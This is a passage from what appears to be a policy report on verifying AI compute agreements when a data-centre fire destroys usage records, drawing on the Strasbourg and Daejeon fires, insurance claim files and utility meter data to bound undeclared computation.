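NASA publishes heat detections from polar-orbiting satellites within a few hours. The finer of its standard products has pixels about 375 metres across, so it can place a fire on a particular campus but not in a particular building. Each satellite passes over most places only twice a day, so it can miss a short fire. Commercial satellites can photograph a collapsed roof in detail the next day, but a fire like Daejeon's, which burned out one room, may leave nothing visible from above.

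Internet measurements cover a wide area quickly. According to the public sources that BEA-RI cites for the websites knocked offline at Strasbourg, the outage also took down 464,000 domain names and about 18% of the active internet addresses attributed to OVHcloud. Such measurements help establish when an outage happened, but they work better for a site that serves chatbot users than for a training cluster, which may have few public addresses.

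Other tenants can be good witnesses because they have their own engineers and their own reasons to find out what happened. Google was a tenant in the Global Switch data centre in Paris where the 2023 leak occurred, and it said that the fire followed the leak. The French industrial inspectorate, whose interests differ from Google's, reported the same sequence and added that the water reached lithium batteries (Inspection des installations classées, 2025).

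Smaller events leave less evidence outside the data centre. If a gas discharge wrecks hard disks without a fire, the fire service may never come. The verifier could then ask the alarm-monitoring company for its log and the gas supplier for the invoice for refilling the cylinders.

Independent evidence is harder to find when the operator is a state body, because the police, the fire service and the grid company may all answer to the same government as the data centre. Under a treaty between rivals, verifiers would therefore give more weight to satellite data, internet measurements and evidence from foreign tenants than in a domestic case, even though these sources are less detailed.

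#### How closely accounts should agree

Honest accounts of a fire differ by minutes. According to Donelan's summary in *OVH data center fire (2021) report*, the Bas-Rhin fire service says the electricity company's crew arrived at Strasbourg at 01:20, while BEA-RI says 01:27. BEA-RI's report dates the spread of the fire across the whole first floor to 01:28 in one passage and to 01:42 in another. An English account by Data Center Dynamics says the grid supply was cut at 01:30, 20 minutes earlier than the time given in the report it summarises.

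"Power off" could also refer to several different times that night. OVHcloud cut SBG2's backup power at 01:13, and the grid company cut the supply at 01:50. Charged batteries kept feeding SBG2, so current was still present there at 02:14. The whole site was not free of current until 03:28. If an operator says its machines stopped at 01:13 and the fire log shows the power going off at 03:28, both may be right.

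A difference of a quarter of an hour between sources' times is therefore no reason for suspicion, but a difference of several hours is, unless a wrongly set clock explains it. The verifier should find out what each source measured and whether its clock was synchronised, and use original logs where available.

### How investigators find origin and cause

The standard reference for fire investigators is NFPA 921, a guide from the US National Fire Protection Association. Courts and investigators elsewhere also use it. It tells investigators to find where a fire started, called its origin, before looking for the cause.

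Investigators locate a fire's origin by combining witness accounts, recordings and alarm data with the marks left by heat and smoke, and with knowledge of how fires grow. They often remove the debris in layers and put objects back where they stood. The cause has four parts: the first material to burn, the source of heat that lit it, the oxygen supply, and the circumstances that brought these together. A faulty cable near cardboard is a possible cause, but investigators still have to show that the cable could have become hot enough to light the cardboard, and at the right time.

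NFPA 921 advises fire investigators to treat each explanation as a hypothesis and try to disprove it against the evidence. It also rejects "negative corpus" reasoning, in which an investigator rules out every accidental cause he can think of and concludes that someone must have set the fire. An arson finding needs positive evidence, because otherwise a gap in the investigator's knowledge, such as of UPS faults, would count against the building's owner.

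Fires traditionally fall into four classes:

- An **accidental** fire has a proven cause that involves no intention to start or spread a fire where it should not be. Carelessness counts as accidental, even if it is a crime.
- A **natural** fire results from something like lightning or an earthquake, without human involvement.
- An **incendiary** fire is one that somebody deliberately set where there should be no fire.
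- An **undetermined** fire is one whose cause investigators have not proved to an acceptable level of certainty.

A finding that the fire was accidental or natural is evidence against a staged loss. If the fire was set deliberately, that is not yet evidence that the operator was responsible, because a vandal, an angry former employee or a foreign government might have set it. Investigators would still have to establish who set it and for whom.

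#### Why so many causes remain undetermined

A fire destroys much of the evidence of how it began. The worst damage is often away from the origin, where there was plenty of air. In an exercise in Las Vegas in 2005, 53 fire investigators examined two rooms that had burned for about two minutes after flashover, the point at which everything in a room is alight. They had to identify the quarter of each room where the fire had started. Three were right about the first room and three about the second. Random guessing would have given about 13 correct answers for each room.

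SBG2 burned for hours. Without video and alarm data, investigators at a site like that would have little chance of finding the cabinet where the fire started, let alone the fault inside it.

The exact cause of a fire at a records archive can also remain unknown. In July 1973 a fire at the National Personnel Records Center in St Louis destroyed between 16 and 18 million files on former members of the US armed forces, and investigators never established exactly what caused it.

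An undetermined cause should therefore change the verifier's opinion very little. The starting estimate used earlier for the chance of a staged loss was 2%. If 40% of accidental fires of this size and 60% of deliberate ones end up undetermined (both figures are invented), an undetermined finding raises that chance to about 3%. The finding would matter more if the operator had obstructed the investigation, because the obstruction itself would be evidence of staging.

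### Strasbourg: a known origin and an unproved cause

BEA-RI located the start of the Strasbourg fire without entering SBG2. It used the surviving video, alarm and sensor data, and interviews with OVHcloud's staff, the UPS manufacturer, the grid company and one of the court's experts.

The video shows fire breaking out at 00:35 in a UPS unit and, almost at once, in a separate battery room. Two fires starting together in different rooms can be a sign of arson, so investigators look for anything that might connect them. Here the batteries were wired to the UPS, and an electrical fault could affect both. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* describes the fire service's report, according to which an inverter (the part of a UPS that turns battery current into mains current) caught fire first. The two accounts don't quite agree, but both place the start in the power equipment.

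The same UPS had repeatedly switched, for no known reason, into bypass mode, which sends mains power straight to the servers. Technicians worked on it in the days before the fire and noted nothing unusual in their reports. OVHcloud's founder said soon afterwards that a UPS supplying SBG2 had been serviced the day before the fire and was one of two burning when the firefighters arrived.

Sensors on the back of the UPS recorded an odd jump in humidity at about 23:15 and a much sharper rise just after 00:30. From 23:15, the low point of the room's regular temperature cycle also crept up from 23.5°C to 24°C. Water in a UPS can cause a short circuit, and there was cooling equipment nearby, but BEA-RI could not tell whether the first jump was real moisture or a measurement error. It listed a leak or damp as one of three possible causes, along with a mistake during maintenance and use of the UPS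 outside its normal range.

Other evidence narrowed the possible causes slightly. The grid company reported nothing abnormal on its network that night. The batteries were lead-acid, a type in which internal short circuits are rare, although nothing monitored their condition. The UPS's electrical readings would have helped most, but OVHcloud said it did not have them.

BEA-RI published its report in May 2022, 14 months after the fire, and left the precise cause to the court's experts, who were testing similar equipment. Two months later OVH (2022) sent a detailed reply, saying that the firefighters had two hydrants available, not one, and defending its battery maintenance. OVH did not propose a cause, which is not evasive in itself, since a company facing lawsuits has good reason to leave that question to the experts.

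The first two court rulings did not depend on the cause of the fire either. *Incendie OVH* (Wery, 2023) reports that the first held OVHcloud liable for where it kept the backups, and the second for giving wrong information about a backup server's location. A court can decide who should pay for lost data without deciding what started the fire. BTW Media treats BEA-RI's 2022 report as the most authoritative public reconstruction, but notes that it is not a finding of legal responsibility.

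A verifier would still have learned enough at Strasbourg to consider a staged loss very unlikely. Video captured the fire starting in equipment with a history of unexplained faults, and BEA-RI found nothing that pointed to a deliberate act. Identifying the exact fault would matter to engineers and insurers, but would add little evidence about whether the loss was staged.

The delay is typical. BEA-RI said it might supplement its Strasbourg report once the court's experts had finished, as it has done for a battery fire at an electricity substation. That supplement, *Rapport d'enquête additionnel sur l'incendie du poste de transformation RTE de Perles-et-Castelet* (2022), appeared two years after the fire. BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie survenu le 6 avril 2023* (2026), on a battery fire at a solar plant in Corsica, took three years and four months. A verifier can't leave a gap in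 the usage records unresolved for that long. It should give an interim view on the cause after a few weeks, based on the fire's origin and the outside evidence, and say what new finding would change that view.

### Daejeon: negligence, and a rumour

The Daejeon investigation moved faster, partly because workers were handling the batteries when the fire began. BEST Magazine reports that police brought in 20 forensic investigators, three of them specialists in lithium batteries, and sent the six batteries suspected of starting the fire to the National Forensic Service. By 1 October 2025, five days after the fire, police had four suspects, all for negligence.

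By 23 October police had questioned 29 people and booked five for professional negligence, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025). The five were an official at the data centre, an employee of the project management firm and three employees of construction companies. Police alleged that the workers had not cut the power to the batteries, discharged them properly or used the required insulation. The winning bidders had allegedly passed the job to a third company, which passed it on to two more, although Korean law forbids this. In 2026 South Korea's state auditors also blamed unlicensed subcontractors.

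Police also alleged that the main contractors had falsified employment records to make the subcontractors' workers appear to be their own staff. The forgeries would have hidden illegal subcontracting, which is a simpler explanation for them than the staged loss a verifier might suspect. Investigations of large fires often uncover some wrongdoing, and the verifier has to check whether it is related to the missing records.

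Rumours spread online that someone had burned the centre to destroy evidence. Some people pointed to the hacking magazine *Phrack*, which had reported the month before the fire that intruders had broken into South Korean government systems. Two checks weaken this theory.

The fire began in front of the people moving the batteries, and the police treated it as negligence. To stage the loss, someone would have had to arrange the accident through a chain of subcontractors, and the published police findings contain no sign of that.

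The other check is whether the fire could have destroyed the evidence. *Phrack*'s material came from a copy of an intruder's own computer, which the fire could not reach. Three weeks after the fire, South Korea's intelligence service publicly confirmed a break-in at a government document system. Setting a fire in Daejeon would therefore have been a poor way to keep the intrusion secret. Some server logs may still have burned, and neither check can rule out that someone welcomed their loss.

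Verifiers can test similar rumours about an AI data centre in the same way, by writing down exactly what evidence the fire is supposed to have destroyed, finding out which rack held it, and looking for copies elsewhere. If the evidence was never in the burned room, the rumour is false, whatever caused the fire.

### When record stores burn

Someone might plausibly set a fire to destroy records. The *Crime Classification Manual*, a reference work by former FBI agents and their colleagues, lists "destroying records" as a type of arson set to conceal another crime. The category shows that investigators have met such cases, but not how common they are.

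Iron Mountain, an American company that stores business records for other firms, has had two well-known cases. In March 1997, three fires struck its buildings in South Brunswick, New Jersey, destroying one warehouse and damaging another. The authorities determined that all three were arson. Three fires in one month are very unlikely to be a coincidence, but they don't reveal the motive. Someone might have wanted to destroy a particular customer's files or had a grudge against Iron Mountain.

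In February 2014 a fire at the company's warehouse in Buenos Aires killed ten firefighters and rescue workers. Investigators later concluded that it was deliberate. The warehouse held papers belonging to companies under investigation for money laundering, which led many people to suspect that someone had wanted to destroy evidence.

The presence of those papers is weaker evidence than it seems. If 1% of companies are under investigation at any time (an invented figure), a warehouse with 300 customers has a 95% chance of holding files from at least one of them, so journalists could find a customer with something to hide after almost any large warehouse fire. A deliberate fire makes the suspicion more serious, but investigators still have to link the fire to a particular customer and set of files.

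An AI data centre with a single operator is different because there is only one obvious candidate. Whether the timing is suspicious then depends on how often inspectors visit. If they come once a year, only about 2% of accidental fires will happen in the week before a visit, so a fire in that week deserves a close look. If they come every 30 days, the share rises to 23%, and the coincidence means little. The verifier should also count only events that the operator knew about, so a fire just before an unannounced inspection is not suspicious unless word of the visit had leaked.

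Almost any date can look suspicious to someone searching for a motive. Claims Journal reported that the Strasbourg fire broke out two days after OVHcloud had begun preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone could build a theory on that timing as easily as on the *Phrack* article.

### What the cause leaves open

If the experts eventually prove that damp in a UPS started the Strasbourg fire, that would rule out a staged loss. But, like the faulty battery in the earlier example, it would not show whether anyone had exploited the accident.

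Some of the evidence collected to find a fire's cause also shows how far it spread. At Strasbourg, smoke detectors on every floor of SBG2 went off within 15 minutes. Many detectors in SBG1 went off after about 50 minutes, and many in SBG3 after about 70. A temperature sensor two floors above where the fire started reached the top of its range at about 01:40. A verifier can use logs like these to check whether smoke or heat had reached a hall by the time its records supposedly burned.

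BEA-RI warns that the detectors respond to smoke, not flames, and smoke travels far ahead of a fire. The alarms in SBG3 were genuine, but its servers survived. An operator could show an inspector a genuine alarm log from a hall near the fire and still be lying about the loss of its records, so the inspector has to go into that hall and look at the drives.

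## What an insurance claim can and cannot corroborate

If the operator of a burned data hall had insurance, its claim gives the verifier a second account of the loss, written for the company that has to pay for it. The insurer's adjuster may already be counting machines when the inspector arrives. The claim file can help to confirm which accelerators existed and how many burned, but it seldom covers what they computed or whether copies of their usage records exist elsewhere. There may be no useful file for the largest AI sites, because their owners carry much of the risk themselves.

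### From notice to settlement

When a fire destroys a hall of insured accelerators, the operator notifies its insurer within days, usually through a broker. The notice gives a date, an address and a rough description of the damage, which the verifier can compare with what the operator reported to it. First figures are often wrong, but an operator that told its insurer about one burned hall and the verifier about two would have to explain the discrepancy.

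The insurer then sends a loss adjuster, who visits the site, interviews staff and estimates the cost. If several insurers share the risk, one adjuster often acts for all of them. The adjuster's dated photographs and notes can show which rooms had fire, smoke or water damage and which racks were still standing. At Strasbourg, the cleanup moved many machines within weeks, so an early visit by someone other than the operator is valuable.

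Next, forensic engineers examine the damage. Some look for the cause, alongside the official fire investigation, because the insurer wants to know whether the policy applies and whether a supplier should pay. Others test whether damaged equipment will work again after cleaning, since cleaning a server usually costs less than replacing it. The test results may be more useful to a verifier than the report on the cause, because they can show the condition of individual servers, identified by serial number. If the operator says a server was beyond recovery but the insurer's engineers got it running, the verifier should ask for its drives.

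The operator must also submit a proof of loss, a formal statement of what it lost and what that was worth. In the United States the policyholder often has to swear to it, and common policies require it within 60 days of the insurer's request. The attached equipment list should give serial numbers, purchase dates and prices, with invoices. An outsider can check the invoices with the manufacturer to confirm that the operator bought the machines. The list also commits the operator to a figure for its losses, though in a large claim it may honestly revise that figure several times.

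An insurer that pays for a damaged machine in full can normally take what is left of it (the salvage) or deduct the salvage's value from the payment. A salvage contractor collects the equipment, lists it and sells or scraps it. The verifier can use the contractor's records to confirm which machines reached its warehouse and where they went afterwards. Contractors often wipe or shred storage drives to protect customers' data, so the verifier has to reach the drives before that happens.

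Insurers usually pay large claims in instalments. A payment confirms that the insurer accepted a loss of roughly that size plus the deductible (the part of the loss the policyholder bears). It doesn't confirm every machine listed in the claim, because the insurer and policyholder often settle on a round sum to avoid arguing over each item.

After paying a claim, the insurer may use the policyholder's right to sue to recover its money from whoever caused the fire, such as a battery manufacturer. This is called subrogation. The manufacturer has an incentive to argue that the loss was smaller than claimed or that the operator caused it. If the case reaches court, an outsider may be able to read an equipment list that the manufacturer has already challenged. However, many contracts waive the insurer's right to sue, and many of the remaining disputes end in confidential settlements.

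### What an insurer has reason to check

An insurer pays more if the operator declares more machines lost, so it has good reason to check that the machines existed, were in the building and can't be repaired. At $30,000 per H100, the price used earlier, adding 500 H100s to a claim would cost the insurer $15 million.

Inflating a claim is also risky for the operator. In the UK, for example, an insurer can refuse an entire claim if part of it is fraudulent. An operator that really lost 10,000 accelerators would risk prosecution and the loss of a $300 million payout to gain an extra $15 million.

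That deterrent applies only to what the operator tells the insurer. An operator exploiting a real accident could file an honest claim for one burned hall but tell the verifier that the fire destroyed the records in two. The verifier would notice the difference only if it saw the claim.

Documents from before the disaster are useful because the operator had different incentives then. A higher declared value usually makes a site more expensive to insure, so an operator has some reason to keep that value low before a fire and raise it afterwards. OVHcloud (2025) reports that an outside firm values its most important sites, and that engineers from its broker and insurers inspect most of its industrial sites every year. A verifier could use similar reports to check whether a hall contained roughly as much equipment as the operator later said had burned.

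#### Where the insurer stops checking

An insurer has no financial reason to count losses beyond the policy limit, which is the most it has to pay. A policy with a limit of $3.5 billion would pay for about 117,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. If a fire destroyed a cluster of 200,000, the insurer could stop counting at about 117,000, because the other 83,000 would not change what it owed. The building and power equipment would use up part of the limit too, so it could stop even sooner.

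Small losses have a similar problem. If the damage costs less than the deductible, the insurer pays nothing and may never send anyone.

A property insurer also has little reason to ask what an accelerator computed, since replacing a chip costs the same whether it trained a forbidden model or answered customers' queries. Many property policies exclude lost data or cap the payment for it. Under a standard American form for commercial buildings, the insurer pays only $2,500 a year for electronic data unless the policyholder buys more cover. Large companies negotiate their own terms, but insurers commonly pay the cost of restoring data, not its value to the owner.

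If the operator does claim restoration costs, the verifier should read that part of the file closely. An invoice for copying records from a backup means a backup existed. A bill from a data-recovery laboratory should come with a list of the drives the laboratory could read.

Claims for lost income are another exception, because they could reveal who was renting the accelerators shortly before a fire. To recover the income from a burned hall, the operator has to show what the hall was earning, and the insurer's accountants may ask for customer contracts and past sales. But S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* describes such losses as difficult to insure for the largest cloud companies, because the cost of downtime depends on computing capacity, power use and links to other data centres.

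Outages without physical damage rarely trigger a damage-based policy, according to *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (Wood, 2026). If a power cut erased records held only in powered memory but left the hardware working, the verifier should not expect to find a property claim.

### OVHcloud's figures

OVHcloud went public seven months after the Strasbourg fire, so it had to publish more about the cost than most companies do. The table combines figures from DCD's account of OVHcloud's listing document, OVHcloud's *FY2021 financial performance at the high-end of the guidance* (2021), DCD's *OVHcloud reports 14 percent growth but last year's fire caused a loss* (2022) and OVHcloud's *Condensed half-year consolidated financial statements* (2026).

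| Item | Amount | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Fire costs covered by insurance | €58 million | By September 2021 |
| Scrapping of damaged servers | €15.8 million | Year to August 2021 |
| Replacement servers | €18.4 million | Year to August 2021 |
| All short-term provisions (money set aside for likely costs) | €31.4 million, up from €21,000 | End of August 2021 |
| Further write-down of damaged servers | €3 million | Half-year to February 2022 |
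| Remaining costs of the fire | €1.5 million | Half-year to February 2025 |
| Remaining costs of the fire | None | Half-year to February 2026 |

Insurance had covered €58 million within about six months, while experts were still looking for the cause. Fire policies cover most accidental causes, so an insurer can pay without knowing which one was responsible. Payment suggests the insurer had found no grounds to refuse, such as arson by the policyholder, so it is modest evidence against a staged loss. It is not evidence against the policyholder having taken advantage of a real accident.

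The €58 million also can't be converted into a number of servers. DCD put OVHcloud's actual spending by then at €61 million, while the possible total of €105 million included reserves for customers' claims. Customer vouchers alone came to €28.3 million.

The scrapping figure is a better check on the number of machines. Dividing €15.8 million by the 14,046 servers lost in SBG2 gives about €1,100 each, which is plausible for partly depreciated web servers. The true average is probably lower because the fire also destroyed servers in SBG1. A verifier could run the same test on an AI site. Ten thousand H100s would have cost about $300 million new, so if the operator wrote off only $30 million, the verifier should ask whether the chips were old, leased or still working.

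Published accounts may combine the relevant figures into a single net amount. DCD lists €39.2 million of exceptional charges from the fire, but OVHcloud's income statement for the year shows a net cost of only €9.5 million under unusual items. Insurance income probably explains much of the difference. The verifier needs the separate entries, which the company's auditors will have seen.

OVHcloud was still writing down damaged servers between six months and a year after the fire, so an operator's count of dead machines can honestly rise over time. The company was still recording costs from the fire almost four years afterwards. According to Donelan's summary, OVHcloud said in March 2022 that it could not respond in detail to the fire service's report because it was still working with its insurers and government agencies.

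A company making an insurance claim wants its insurer to accept that its losses are large, but if it is about to sell shares, it also wants investors to believe they are manageable. If an operator reports the same number of destroyed machines to both, that number is more credible than if it appeared only in the claim.

Customers' claims may contain more information about lost data than the property claim. Computer Weekly quotes a representative of Ziegler & Associates, a law firm acting for OVHcloud customers, who said that some had hired expensive specialists to try to recreate their websites. To win compensation, these customers had to explain what they had lost. An AI developer that rented accelerators in a burned data hall might make a similar claim against the cloud company and describe the training runs it could not recover.

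### Rented, state-owned and war-damaged sites

The fire at Pangyo in October 2022 began in batteries at a data centre run by SK C&C and cut off the servers of its best-known tenant, the messaging company Kakao. In a shared building like this, the landlord normally insures the building and power equipment, and each tenant insures its own servers. A third insurer may cover the landlord's liability to the tenants. If the three insurers disagree about who should pay, each may hold a different part of the evidence. Insurance would normally be divided the same way at the STT GDC site in New Delhi. The landlord's claim after a fire there might not list any accelerators, so a verifier would need the tenants' claims too.

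Governments often bear their own losses instead of buying insurance. At a state site like Daejeon, the nearest equivalent to an insurer's file may be the government's inventory, its emergency budget requests and its auditors' findings. The auditors in the Daejeon case found that the agency had underestimated the damage. But auditors look mainly for waste and negligence, and under a treaty between rivals they would answer to the state being verified.

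Most commercial property policies exclude war damage, although companies can buy separate cover. An insurer that refuses a claim on this ground needs evidence that a military attack caused the damage, so even a refusal could help confirm the attack. But once the insurer decides it owes nothing, it has no reason to count the machines.

The strikes on AWS in the Gulf also show how long a count might take. Dalatey (2026), in *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored*, reports that six months after the attacks, AWS could not restore access to its Bahrain facility or to one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that some customers' data in both countries is permanently lost. That data would have been lost whether or not any insurer paid.

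### Reconciling three counts

In a hypothetical example, an operator tells the verifier that a fire destroyed 10,000 accelerators. The operator's proof of loss lists 9,400, and the salvage contractor identifies 8,900. The verifier should treat the two differences separately, because their likely explanations differ.

| Difference | What it might innocently mean | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| 600 declared to the verifier but missing from the proof of loss | Someone else owned and insured them; the operator counted machines that had only lost power | Serial numbers and the owner of each; leases; the other owners' claims; logs of restarted machines |
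| 500 on the proof of loss but not identified in salvage | Heat destroyed their labels; they are still under debris; they went to a repair workshop | The contractor's intake and shipping records; a plan of the racks; laboratory examination of unidentified boards |

The 600 chips missing from the proof of loss would be worth $18 million new, and few companies would forget to claim that much. If a leasing company owned them, its contract and its own insurance claim should quickly confirm it. Servers often hold eight accelerators each, so the 600 could be exactly 75 servers, perhaps all from one leased row. A verifier should look for such a pattern before suspecting anything worse. If the 600 were in a neighbouring hall where the fire only cut the power, the operator's report was wrong and the chips' usage records may still exist.

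The 500 accelerators missing from salvage are about 5% of those listed in the proof of loss. A gap that size might be unremarkable in a collapsed building, but it would be strange in a hall where the racks are still standing. The verifier should ask where each one was on the rack plan. Melted labels are a reasonable explanation if most of the missing accelerators stood where the fire was hottest, but the operator has more to explain if they came from the edge of the room, where neighbouring machines still have readable labels.

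It also helps to find out what the salvage contractor counted. One contractor may record each accelerator, while another records whole servers or weighs pallets of scrap. The insurer may have accepted the figure of 9,400 based on purchase invoices and a rack plan, without seeing every chip. In that case, its payment would not show whether the missing 500 had burned.

The verifier should match serial numbers as well as totals. Suppose 200 of the 8,900 accelerators in salvage were never on the operator's list, because the contractor had mixed in equipment from another hall. Then only 8,700 of the declared accelerators are in salvage, and 1,300 are missing, rather than the 1,100 the verifier would calculate from the totals alone.

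Missing accelerators matter partly because they might still work. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,100 accelerators would need about 263 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. The verifier should keep the missing serial numbers on a watch list and ask the manufacturer to report any that come in for repair. One working chip from the list would show that the count was wrong, though the cause could be a mix-up at the warehouse.

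Even if an insurance claim perfectly matches the operator's account of the loss, most of the verifier's problem remains, because confirming that every chip burned does not reduce the amount of undeclared computation that the gap in the records could hide. Comparing the two shows which missing records a fire could have destroyed. How much a shortfall should count against the operator depends on the rest of the evidence.

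### How the largest AI sites are insured

The sites that matter most to a verifier may have the least complete insurance files. S&P Global Ratings estimates the insurable value of some large campuses at $20 billion to $30 billion each. Some large insurers now offer limits in the low single-digit billions for one data centre, and groups of insurers combine to offer more. Insurance Business' *Aon raises data center insurance program to $3.5 billion* describes a programme from the broker Aon that draws on insurers worldwide. The programme's full $3.5 billion would cover only 12% to 18% of the insurable value of one of those large campuses.

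Owners can combine several sources of cover, but gaps remain. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half the value of a very large campus may be uninsured. S&P Global Ratings expects owners to bear some or all of the risk to computing equipment and lost income. For a verifier, the computing equipment is the worst part to leave uninsured, because outside insurers may examine the building and cooling system closely while having little money at stake in the accelerators.

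Other sites are over-insured. In *Over-insured data centers are a growing problem, Willis says* (Rosanes, 2026), the broker Willis attributes this to demand for cover growing faster than careful measurement of the risk. A policy limit is therefore a poor estimate of what a building contained. The list of insured equipment is more useful, if the operator kept it up to date.

Many large companies insure themselves partly through a captive, an insurance company they own. A captive can produce the same proof of loss, adjuster's report and payment as an outside insurer, but the money stays within the group, so an inflated claim costs the group nothing overall. The verifier should find out how much of the loss fell on outside reinsurers, which insure other insurers. If a reinsurer had to pay for everything above the first $100 million, for example, it would have good reason to test a claim for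 $300 million.

New ways of spreading the risk could further weaken the link between a payment and a count of machines. Claims Journal's *Zurich Sees Data Center Boom Spurring Insurance Securitization* (2026) reports that the insurer Zurich expects the industry may soon have to sell some data-centre risk to investors as securities. Some existing securities of this kind pay out when an earthquake or storm reaches a certain strength. A payment under those terms would confirm that the earthquake or storm reached that strength, but it could be made without anyone inspecting the servers.

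#### When there is no claim

The absence of a claim means little until the verifier knows what cover the operator had. *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) describes sceptical insurers as a new obstacle for developers, so an honest operator may have been unable to buy a suitable policy. An insured operator may also have decided not to make a small claim because the rise in premiums would cost more than the payout.

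A missing claim would be much harder to explain if the operator had ample cover and a $300 million loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of honest operators in that position would not claim, compared with 30% of dishonest ones who feared an adjuster's questions. A verifier who had put the chance of dishonesty at 10% would then raise it to 40%. If the operator had no outside insurance, no claim would be expected and the chance would stay at 10%. The result depends heavily on the 30%, which nobody has measured, so a verifier should treat the missing claim as a reason to ask questions and give it little weight on its own.

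### Access to agree in advance

An insurer has no general duty to show its files to an AI inspectorate. A court might eventually order disclosure, but a verifier can't wait years for a lawsuit. The operator's consent may not be enough either, because the adjuster works for the insurer. The agreement should therefore require operators to buy policies that give the verifier access to:

- the notice of loss and every version of the equipment list, with serial numbers, on the day the insurer receives them
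- the adjuster's photographs and room plans, and any test results for damaged equipment
- the salvage records, with time to examine storage drives before anyone wipes or destroys them
- the breakdown behind any settlement, or the reasons for refusing the claim
- the inspection reports and equipment valuations from before the disaster

Insurers can impose detailed requirements when they want to, as OVHcloud's experience shows. It had to meet a binding specification from its insurer to obtain cyber cover, and after the fire it struggled to renew its French property insurance until it had improved its fire protection. Its premium for 2026 then fell by about 59%. A treaty body would still have to persuade insurers that the requirement it wanted was worth the trouble.

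They would probably object mainly that disclosure could harm a case against a supplier. The verifier could let them remove legal advice and prices from the file, since it mostly needs each machine's serial number, location and condition. It could also read the documents at the adjuster's office and take no copies of anything commercially sensitive.

Self-insured companies, captives and state sites need a different rule. After any loss above an agreed size, the operator should have to appoint an independent adjuster from a list that the verifier has approved, for a fee that does not depend on the result. This adjuster would lack an insurer's financial reason to find missing machines, so the verifier should set the counting method and attend the salvage itself. The verifier could also ask the adjuster to record where each server's usage logs were stored and whether the drives that held them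 are still readable, which an ordinary insurer rarely does.

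## Reconstructing the missing usage from records kept elsewhere

An insurance file can show that accelerators burned, but it rarely shows what they had been computing. If the fire destroyed the local logs, the verifier can try to rebuild the record from sources kept elsewhere. The electricity company metered the site, network carriers measured its traffic, customers kept invoices, and the operator may have left job records or saved models in other buildings. These sources can restore much of the missing record, but the ones the operator can't influence contain the least detail about the work.

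### Sources outside the building

| Source | Independence from the operator | Did the machines run? | How hard? | What did they run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter data | High, unless one government controls both | Yes, for the site as a whole | Roughly | No |
| Carriers' traffic totals | High, except on the operator's own fibre | Only if the work involved outside traffic | Poorly | Hints, mainly for chatbot services |
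| Customers' invoices and logs | Medium; low if the customer belongs to the same group | Invoices show reserved time; logs show activity | Sometimes, from logs | Often, from logs |
| Job schedulers and saved models at other sites | Low | Yes | Partly | Yes, if genuine |

Utilities usually record a large customer's consumption every 15 or 30 minutes and keep the figures for years, so the verifier can probably get them long after a fire. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site may also generate its own power, in which case the verifier needs the fuel supplier's records as well.

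Meters inside the building can show where the power went, if someone copied their readings off site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site where each main switchboard supplies about 2.7 megawatts of computing equipment. At a site like that, 25 megawatts of unexplained power would match the load of about nine switchboards, and the verifier could check whether those switchboards supplied the halls that burned. Readings from the racks' own power supplies are less reliable. Meta found that they consistently overstated consumption, so an honest operator's figures may add up to more than the utility's.

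Carriers often charge by traffic, so they may keep monthly totals after deleting more detailed records. These totals are most useful for testing a claim that the site was answering chatbot users. At the 200 bytes per token that Cankaya and colleagues assume, 5 trillion tokens would produce about a petabyte of outgoing traffic. If the carriers measured only a tenth of that, the operator would have to explain the gap, perhaps by showing that it sent tokens in batches. Low traffic is not evidence against training, because training needs little communication with the outside.

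Customers hold copies of the cloud company's invoices, so the operator can't quietly change them. But an invoice shows how long the GPUs were reserved, which can be longer than they were active. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days. In jobs lasting at least two hours, the GPUs were active for 61% of the time the jobs held them. They had a program loaded but were idle for another 15%, and had nothing loaded for the remaining 24%. For more detail, the verifier needs the customer's logs, which may name the model and give the number of training steps.

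The operator's records at other sites contain the most detail, but the operator can also alter them most easily. A company with several data centres may use one job scheduler (the software that assigns work to machines) for all of them. Checkpoints, the saved versions of a model, may also survive elsewhere. The verifier should give most weight to records that match a commitment it already holds, and check the rest against the site's utility meter. Lei and colleagues matched each GPU's power readings to scheduler records second by second. Utility meter readings are much coarser, but if the scheduler shows 20,000 accelerators starting a job at noon, the site's consumption should rise sharply soon afterwards.

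### An energy bound

Verifiers can use electricity figures to estimate the most undeclared computation that could have taken place. For example, a building with 50,000 H100 accelerators might draw about 70 megawatts at full load, including everything else on the meter. This is based on Ardestani and colleagues' estimate that 150 megawatts would support 108,000 H100s. The 50 megawatts given earlier for a site of this size came from a rougher estimate.

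In the 30 days before a fire, the utility's meter shows an average of 60 megawatts. Surviving records of declared work account for 35 megawatts. The calculation for the rest is:

- 60 − 35 = 25 megawatts
- 25 megawatts × 720 hours = 18 gigawatt-hours
- 25 ÷ 70 × 50,000 ≈ 17,900 accelerators
- 17,900 × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 2.592 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

The result is nearly twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Like the earlier bound on hidden computation, it is only an upper limit. It assumes that power rises in proportion to computation, that cooling needs stayed constant, and that the declared work used 35 megawatts.

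Idle accelerators also use power. In Lei and colleagues' example, an Nvidia L40S drew about 35 watts with nothing loaded and 110 watts with an idle program loaded. In a separate test, the power draw was still elevated after more than half an hour of inactivity. If the building would draw 20 megawatts with every accelerator idle, how much this changes the result depends on how the operator calculated the 35 megawatts.

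If the operator included the whole building's idle power, the other 25 megawatts all went into extra computation. Each busy accelerator would add one kilowatt to the idle load, so 25,000 could have been doing undeclared work. If the operator counted only the 25,000 accelerators doing declared work, the other 25,000 would use 10 megawatts just by being switched on. The remaining 15 megawatts could have powered undeclared work on 15,000 of them.

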